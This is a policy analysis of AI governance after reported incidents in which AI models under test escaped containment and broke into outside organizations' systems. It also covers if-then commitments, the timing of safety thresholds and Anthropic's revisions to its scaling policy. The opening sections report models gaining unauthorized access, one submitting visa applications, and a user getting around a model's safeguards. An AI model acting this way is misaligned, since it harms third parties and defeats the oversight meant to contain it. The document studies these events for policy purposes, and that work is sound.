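OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Anthropic was included because, in a separate incident, one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the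 most advanced models around the world. One subject was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it investigated and found violations, it could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. A fine is far from certain because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

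Europe was therefore better prepared than the United States, which had no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents. Covino and colleagues think that even the states with reporting laws probably could not compel answers, because the intrusion was likely too minor to meet the laws' thresholds. Writing a law before anyone has seen the danger can save years, but it can also leave gaps. The European law may fit this incident badly too, because its drafters exempted the stage of development at which the models escaped.

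In the United States, the clearest new AI safety laws in these months came from California. In September Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment. One gives a state agency until January 2028, about 16 months, to designate organizations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. The other requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, more than two years after the signing. These deadlines give an idea of how long it takes to build such capacity even after a law passes. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the intrusion cannot have inspired them, though it may have made them easier to sign. The Accord asks companies to hire auditors within weeks, long before the California registry is due.

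### Other reasons for governments to act

The Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI began to change in April 2026, three months before the intrusion, after Anthropic presented Mythos. The model's ability to find security weaknesses had alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June, Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under its explicit terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

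Later that week, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version with more safeguards, after Amazon found a way around Fable's protections. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. This was stronger than anything the administration did to OpenAI in response to the intrusion, and it used powers the government already had. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not lead to regulation by itself but added to several other "wake-up moments".

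The timing of the Senate's response also suggests that the intrusion was not its only cause. Hawley and Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI 51 days after its disclosure but only two days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. According to Semafor's sources, his resignation was the main motive for the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. But the August recess may explain part of the delay, both senators cited Hugging Face in their requests, and the resignation might have received much less attention without the intrusion. Still, the resignation harmed nobody, so its effect gives some support to the view that politicians can be moved to act without a disaster.

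Another incident prompted the task force to issue its first directive in October, which told companies to report and correct rogue behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. This seems minor compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but it may have prompted a directive because the government itself was the victim.

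Politicians also had other reasons to act. The elections of 3 November were close, and many communities were angry about data centres. OpenAI had begun lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, which it had not publicly requested in July. Nobody can confidently separate these influences from the intrusion's. The 23 July bill is the easiest response to attribute to the intrusion, because it came two days after the disclosure and before most of the other events. The Accord's promise about unintended hacking is also fairly easy to trace to that summer's incidents, though OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such incidents by then.

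### The eight criteria

The table measures the intrusion against the eight criteria for an effective warning shot.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years |
| Timely | Probably | Hugging Face stopped it, and developers could still improve their controls |
| Visceral | Weakly | It killed nobody and hardly disrupted ordinary life |
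| Sudden | Yes | The intrusion lasted three days |
| Unexpected | Partly | It alarmed people in Washington but surprised few specialists |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible |
| Producing backlash | Partly | Most people favoured slowing down, but concern was already high |
| Met by an available response | Partly | Bills existed, but congressional leaders did not bring them to a vote |

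Attribution is usually one of the harder criteria to meet, but here it was easy. People who agree that an AI did something can still disagree about what went wrong. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to secure its own laboratory. If that is the main problem, better internal controls, which the Accord provides for, are a sensible remedy. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, concluded more broadly that society does not yet know how to build powerful agents safely. If he is right, internal controls are only part of the answer.

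The evidence of a backlash is mixed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. But the poll followed both the resignation and the intrusion, and one poll cannot show a change in opinion. Other surveys had found very high support for safety rules before the intrusion became public.

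The intrusion also gave some people a reason to want more AI. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models and take on more of the defence themselves. All three ideas respond to a real problem, but none would create the strong restraint hoped for in the paper that sets out the eight criteria.

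The last criterion is to have well-placed advocates as well as a worked-out policy. Thune, who controls what the Senate votes on, was about as well placed as an advocate could be, yet the talks still stalled. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill with support from both parties. The criteria don't directly cover whether the people in power want to regulate, which may have mattered more here than any feature of the event. Trump preferred voluntary standards, and the White House produced them.

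### How much changed

The dates support the view that the intrusion moved governments quickly. A bill came within two days and the Accord within ten weeks, while the nuclear industry took nine months to found INPO after the Three Mile Island accident. An administration that took office determined to remove AI rules now has a task force that tells companies to report incidents. That probably would not have happened a year earlier.

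A less flattering reading is that most of this activity created no enforceable duty. Governance capacity has grown only a little. There has been some progress on detection, since auditors and a reporting system would both help if they work as planned. The task force could improve decisions, though its present mandate is to work out an approach within 120 days. The Accord gave the federal government no new enforcement power. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but a company that ignored the pledge would not be breaking any new law.

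The second reading better describes the first four and a half months. It also fits the distinction between a first policy window, when governments commit to act, and a second, when they adopt the policy itself. The intrusion clearly helped to open the first window. But it is too early to conclude that the second will stay shut, because Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, a far more visible disaster than the intrusion.

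Governments will learn more from whether companies meet the Accord's deadlines than they did from its signing. If all six companies hire auditors with proper access to unreleased models, governments could learn of the next escape much sooner than they learned of this one. It would be harder to deal with a serious fault that an auditor finds but the company does not want to fix, because as the Accord stands, the auditor's main recourse would be the company's own board.

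## How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a company or government chooses its response to a dangerous AI capability before the capability appears. The companies that signed the White House Accord, by contrast, chose their promises after AI models had broken into other organizations' systems. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, set out the general form in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment: capability X requires mitigations Y, and if Y is late, the company delays release or even development. Without the promise to delay, a company whose protections were late could release the model anyway.

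If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous AI models will arrive, because they expect the commitments to impose different burdens. Someone who thinks such models are a year away expects strong protections soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive expects companies to pay for little beyond regular testing. Karnofsky accepts, though, that the framework will probably never be cautious enough for some people who think the risk is huge and imminent, because no test can completely rule out a capability.

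A commitment can also be useful before any model reaches the threshold, because testers know what to look for and managers know what to build. Anthropic reported that its security team and several other teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next threshold.

### From one policy to sixteen promises

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea with Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to specify which capabilities would be too dangerous for its present protections, which protections it is relying on, how it will test for those capabilities, what it will do if a model reaches them before its protections are adequate, and how others can check that it keeps these commitments. METR hoped that companies could try out such policies quickly and that regulators could learn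 from the results, but it did not expect voluntary policies to contain the risk.

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without help. Anthropic thought it too early to define level 4, but promised to do so before training a level-3 model. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

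On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind by early 2025. They included Amazon, Meta, Samsung, China's Zhipu and a state-backed institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the end of the summit to work on shared thresholds, including thresholds for AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

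The Seoul promise was weaker than it sounds, because each company would set its own thresholds and could keep the promise by choosing one that its models were unlikely to reach. Still, the idea of if-then commitments spread quickly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's.

### A commitment on chemical and biological weapons

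Karnofsky's main example is the risk that an AI model could replace a human expert who advises someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the necessary skills. One estimate given to the US Congress was that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. Very few of them would want to cause a pandemic. A model that could coach anyone through the work would remove the need for skill and so create something close to Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability. Karnofsky concedes that strict controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might still make the weapons infeasible to produce.

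The capability threshold has to describe who the model is helping and how much that help achieves. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

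The ideal test would give such people the model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no AI. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it in several ways:

- Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism.
- A human expert can play the part of a future AI and advise novices by text message. This shows which steps people need help with, and whether remote advice is enough to make the threat real.
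- The model can answer written questions about biology and chemistry. This is cheap and fast, and was the most common method in 2024.

Written questions are much easier than coaching a novice, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, so the easiest tests to run stop being reassuring as models improve. Karnofsky wants developers to prepare what he calls "limit evals", the hardest tests they could feasibly run. In this case, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could show it was harmless, and the developer should act as though it had reached the threshold.

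The commitment then requires two protections. First, the model's safeguards must reliably stop even a determined user from getting the advice, which a company can check by having specialists try to break them. Second, security must be strong enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. That is also a reason not to publish the weights of any model beyond this threshold, although Karnofsky leaves the question undecided because open models also have large benefits.

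Under a voluntary policy, the company itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. At Anthropic in 2023, a designated officer was responsible for carrying out the policy and reported quarterly to the board and to the trust that helps oversee the company. The board had to approve any change to the policy. These arrangements make it harder to quietly ignore a bad result, but the people judging the evidence still work for a company that would lose money from a delay. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments will eventually need outside auditors and regulation to succeed.

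Anthropic's 2023 policy was unusually specific about what would happen if a model triggered a test. If the next level's protections were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate, with four possible outcomes:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would design a new one and revise the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would wait until the protections for storing it were in place.
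- If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights at once and senior executives would consider deleting them.
- If customers were already using the model, Anthropic would stop offering it to new ones and check whether existing uses were an emergency.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That makes the rest of the procedure more believable, because a company that would go bankrupt during a six-month delay is unlikely to accept one.

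### Choosing the tripwire

Help with weapons is only one possible tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for choosing others:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would endanger society.
- Reducing the risk may require difficult protections. If a cheap measure is enough, a developer can adopt it now and does not need a tripwire.
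- The possible damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes many familiar worries. AI could make fraud much easier, for example, but banks would probably improve their defences after the first cases, before total losses became catastrophic. A tripwire is more useful when the first case could be a disaster.

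Karnofsky listed six capabilities that seemed to him to meet the criteria. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, and the other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He thought the case for the cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, but a model's cyber ability alarmed Washington in April 2026. He presents the list as a sketch. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he later joined the company.

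### How early the trigger must come

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the protections. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger the day after a test, and the developer finds out three months later. Another six months pass before the protections work. The trigger must therefore come at least nine months before the danger.

To set a threshold, the developer has to turn those nine months into a level of capability. If measured capability doubles every four months, it doubles 9/4 = 2.25 times in nine months, and 2^2.25 is about 4.8. The trigger has to be at about one fifth of the dangerous level. More generally, if t is the time between tests, L the lead time for the protections and d the doubling time, the highest safe trigger, as a fraction of the dangerous level, is

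1 / 2^((t + L) / d)

The table shows how the answer changes with each quantity.

| Time between tests | Lead time for protections | Doubling time | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 months | 21% of the dangerous level |
| 1 month | 6 months | 4 months | 30% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 35% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 4 months | 7% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 4% |

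Halving the time it takes to build the protections helps more than testing every month. Faster progress does the most harm, because if capability doubles every two months, the developer has to start work when its model is only about a twenty-third as capable as a dangerous one. Many people inside the company will then think it is too early to spend the money, and they may be right, since it is hard to predict from a model that far below the threshold when a later one will reach it.

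If a company promises to pause development as soon as a test detects the trigger, the model gets no more capable while the company builds the protections, so the margin has to cover only the three months between tests. The trigger can then be at about 60 per cent of the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy worked roughly this way, though it measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The company would test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the level of concern, so that a model that passed the trigger just after one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next, with a little room for training to continue while staff ran the tests. The margin included no time for building protections because Anthropic had promised to pause until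 they were ready.

A company that gives up the promise to pause therefore needs a much lower trigger to be equally safe. A company that does pause stops only its own models, so a competitor that is a few months behind and keeps going will still build the dangerous model. METR proposed an escape clause for this situation that would let a developer continue if it had tried everything else and openly told its staff, board and government that its work was no longer safe.

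The calculation also assumes that capability rises smoothly on a scale where doubling is meaningful. A score of 60 per cent on a written test cannot double, and on most scales nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

### Where the design can fail

Many thresholds have been too vague to apply. Google DeepMind's first framework referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop biological threats, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". Two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results met either threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that companies generally do not specify which tests would detect the capabilities they name. Karnofsky defends the early drafts by arguing that waiting for thorough research could have taken years. That is a fair defence of a first version, but a vague threshold leaves a company room to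 interpret it in its own favour when a delay would be most expensive.

A company may also have no threshold where it needs one. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability "High", which led to additional safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so its if-then commitment did not require any precautions, though the company could still take them.

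Even a precise threshold depends on tests that can show whether a model has reached it. A model may score poorly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, or score well because it memorized similar problems during training. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky's February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that more than nine months after the activation, and after a well-funded randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

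He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. A company can spend a long time in the "grey zone" between those points. Acting when it cannot rule out a danger is sensible if the protections are not too burdensome, as was the case in 2025, but this rule is much harder to follow if it requires stopping for years. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests treating clear evidence that researchers cannot develop reliable tests in time as itself a trigger for a pause.

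Capability can also jump between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 10 per cent for how often it promises to test. The developer mentions a safety buffer but does not define it, and it promises to reassess later versions of a model if they have "meaningful new capabilities". This is partly circular, because the company must notice an improvement before it runs the full assessment, and by then the jump may be too large for its protections. The developer also promises an assessment for a model's first external release, which may be too late for dangers that arise inside the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped during testing. Testing at fixed intervals, as in Anthropic's first policy, avoids the circularity but cannot rule out a jump larger than the buffer.

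An if-then commitment is hardest to repair when it requires protections that nobody knows how to build. Anthropic's staff generally understood levels 4 and 5 to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. By early 2026 the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it to similar effect. RAND, an American research organization, had already judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) presents these policies as roadmaps that help security keep pace with AI, but they are of limited use when the protections they require may be unachievable.

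Karnofsky reports that this put enormous pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he does not think their judgements were unreasonable. By contrast, the level-3 goal of stopping users from getting around safeguards on weapons advice was difficult but achievable. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without a policy very like the one it had. He concludes that commitments work best when they set ambitious targets that a company can meet. Anthropic has since moved away from the implied promise to pause on its own.

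His conclusion about motivation is persuasive, but a target that a company can meet may still leave its model too dangerous to release. When no adequate protection exists, the delay is the only part of the commitment that can prevent harm. METR acknowledged in 2023 that some capabilities might call for an indefinite pause. Anyone who signs such a commitment should expect that they may have to stop, and a company that would not stop unless others did should say so before it reaches the threshold.

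If-then commitments also work poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, like Bostrom's Type-2b dangers, because there may be no single capability to test for. Nobody can write a tripwire for an unforeseen danger, either. Some protections would still help, since securing model weights is useful against many kinds of misuse.

### Planning government responses

Governments can use the same method. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a group of researchers' proposal for a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions to candidate policy responses. The conditions could include both capabilities found in tests and harms that have already happened. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a government could have decided what it would do if a model escaped from a test and broke into another company, without having to predict when that would happen or which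 company would be responsible.

The proposal also addresses the view that policy should wait for evidence. People who hold this view are asked what evidence would be enough, and if they name it, no restriction takes effect until that evidence appears. Those who refuse to name any may simply oppose regulation.

A list of candidate responses has no legal force, however. *Transformer* warns that governments may be too late if they wait for a model to reach a tripwire and then spend 24 months passing a law. Those 24 months and the nine in the timing example add up to 33. If capability doubles every four months, the trigger would have to be set at about one three-hundredth of the dangerous level, which is far too low to be useful evidence. At least the basic legal framework has to exist before a model reaches the tripwire.

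There are three main views about who should write the commitments. Companies could write them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and follow them, or governments could write them themselves. *Transformer* favours the second, which was also the approach of the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. This approach seems reasonable while nobody knows which tests and protections work best. But it lets companies choose weak thresholds, so a regulator would eventually need the power to reject them.

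### The retroactive argument

Some people argue that AI has already crossed the tripwires that a careful person would once have set. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical commitment written in 2020. It would have required a pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned (including by pretending to share its developers' aims), broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post argues that models have now done or nearly done all three, and that companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and companies put them in place. On this view, it matters little whether each case strictly qualifies, because developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

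One reply is that nobody made this commitment. Much of the value of an if-then commitment comes from people agreeing to it before they know which side the evidence will support. Someone who writes the conditions afterwards can choose ones that AI has already met, or ones it has not, to suit their own position.

The conditions also fit Karnofsky's criteria poorly. "Some degree" of agency is not tied to any particular catastrophe and is too vague to guide a test. Millions of people now use AI agents for ordinary work, so pausing at the first sign of agency would probably have been a mistake. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this kind of error by letting the company replace a test that proved too cautious.

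The containment condition is harder to dismiss, because the Hugging Face intrusion was much more than a toy example. Many people in 2020 would surely have seen it as a reason to stop and investigate. A reader of the post suggests that retroactive commitments could counter people's tendency to get used to each new step. Dubey's experiments on what people come to see as normal support the concern about this tendency.

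The argument therefore supports reviewing old thresholds more than it supports an automatic pause. When a model passes a threshold and the developer wants to raise it, the developer should have to show that the threshold is too cautious, given what it has learned since setting it. A developer might be able to show this for a threshold on agency, because years of use have shown that many agents are harmless. A developer whose models have just escaped would find it much harder to show that containment no longer matters.

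## Whether AI companies kept their if-then commitments

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training a model if the necessary protections were not ready. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, before its models reached the levels where it expected the protections to be hardest to build. In November 2026 it announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Later that month it disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, though its policy did not require one. OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026. Both companies have continued to test their models and add safeguards, but neither is known to have stopped because a preset threshold required it to.

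### What became of Anthropic's 2023 promises

Anthropic revised its policy three times before the large rewrite of February 2026. It publishes a history of the changes, so readers can trace what happened to individual promises.

| Promise in 2023 | What happened | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test at least every three months | One round was three days late; the interval became six months in October 2024 | Rushed tests were of lower quality |
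| Keep a sixfold safety margin | Tests in one area were not designed to show it; Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 | Nobody could predict the right margin with confidence |
| Apply level-3 protections to models that show early signs of copying themselves | Became a prompt for further testing in October 2024 | Such models did not need level-3 protections |
| Define level 4 before training a level-3 model | Dropped in March 2025 | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
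| Apply level-3 protections when a model needs them | Done in May 2025 | |
| Pause if the protections are not ready | Dropped in February 2026 | Less careful competitors might carry on |

Anthropic itself reported the late tests and the missing margin after reviewing its first year under the policy. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the resulting risk minimal, which seems fair, and its reasons for changing the rules were sensible. But testing less often means the trigger has to be set lower. If capability doubles every four months and the company pauses as soon as it detects the trigger, moving from three to six months between tests lowers the highest safe trigger from about 60 to 35 per cent of the dangerous level. If the company hasn't promised to pause and needs six months to build the protections, the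 highest safe trigger falls to about 12 per cent.

The timing of some changes is harder to defend. Anthropic dropped its promise to define level 4 at about the time the definition was due, less than two months before it applied level-3 protections to a model. On 14 May 2025 the company also narrowed the level-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal a model's weights. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger. That may well be right for this kind of misuse, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it.

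The level-3 protections are the best example of an if-then commitment that worked. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company found it could do this at a reasonable cost, and some competitors built similar classifiers against biological weapons.

A company can activate a protection on time and still fail to provide it reliably. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's second report about the dangers of its models, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the company had failed to notice. If the whole gap came after May 2025, it covered most of the 15 months up to the report. Anthropic raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk, though it still rated the risk no higher than "low".

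### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company sets out what every developer should do at each threshold, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Four things replaced the old commitment:

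- Separate plans and recommendations. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap. This contains goals for security and other protections, which the company calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It promises to report publicly on its progress.
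- Risk Reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic explains what its models can do, how it protects against misuse and loss of control, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.
- Conditional delays. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs.

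The plans can differ greatly from the recommendations. For a model that could help a well-funded team create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as those of level 3 to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

The conditional delays also do not cover a very likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with a competitor that has weak protections. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone else is being careful, so the policy allows it to continue. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to do so. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

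Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so they could not persuade governments and competitors to act. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections for higher levels, as Karnofsky also argued.

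Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The company withdrew its promise to pause because it expected a reckless competitor to overtake it if it paused.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The case for calling this a broken promise is fairly strong. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because a company will have good commercial reasons not to pause when the time comes. Competition was not new in 2026. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and added a narrow exception, like the escape clause that METR had proposed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also made a similar promise in Seoul.

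In Anthropic's defence, the 2023 policy allowed changes with the board's approval, and the company announced this one openly. It considered keeping the wording and defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky's point about the pressure on staff also counts in favour of the change.

It seems most accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due. For a legislator or employee who had relied on it, the effect was much the same as if Anthropic had broken it.

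Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that companies will follow their thresholds literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count. His prediction fits Anthropic's treatment of self-copying in 2024. If he is right, outsiders can learn less from a threshold about what a company will do than its wording suggests.

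### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Not all of the changes loosened it. In April the company gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could pause for reasons not listed in the policy. But in July it stopped promising to show the full Risk Reports to all regular staff. At least 200 employees now receive the full reports, and the rest see a version with small omissions.

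The same July revision changed the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches that threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is automating much of the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

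Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count AI help that only offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been half as fast without that help.

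By the summer the company was close to this line. In August it reported that the leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR reviewed that conclusion with access to the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the line by then.

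Later data did not settle whether the threshold had been met. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate's range, about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, included values clearly below and clearly above the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

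Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it wrote in documents for investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened. It also warned that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

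Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for test results. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, and a company that has missed one acceleration has reason to think it could miss another. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report and did not tell investors which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

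### A delay the policy did not require

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and records of all critical development work, which AI searches for signs of misconduct by people or models. It calls for a pause only if one of the two conditions on competitors applies, and neither seems to have applied in November. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly be sure that nobody else would soon build such a model.

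Anthropic slowed down anyway, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its work on alignment. Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

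The delay's purpose is close to what the policy recommends at the automated-research threshold, and Amodei announced the delay 20 days after Anthropic declared that threshold met. The delay and the declaration may well be connected. But Anthropic chose the delay and its length, and will decide when it ends. Under the 2023 promise, the restart would have depended on protections being in place.

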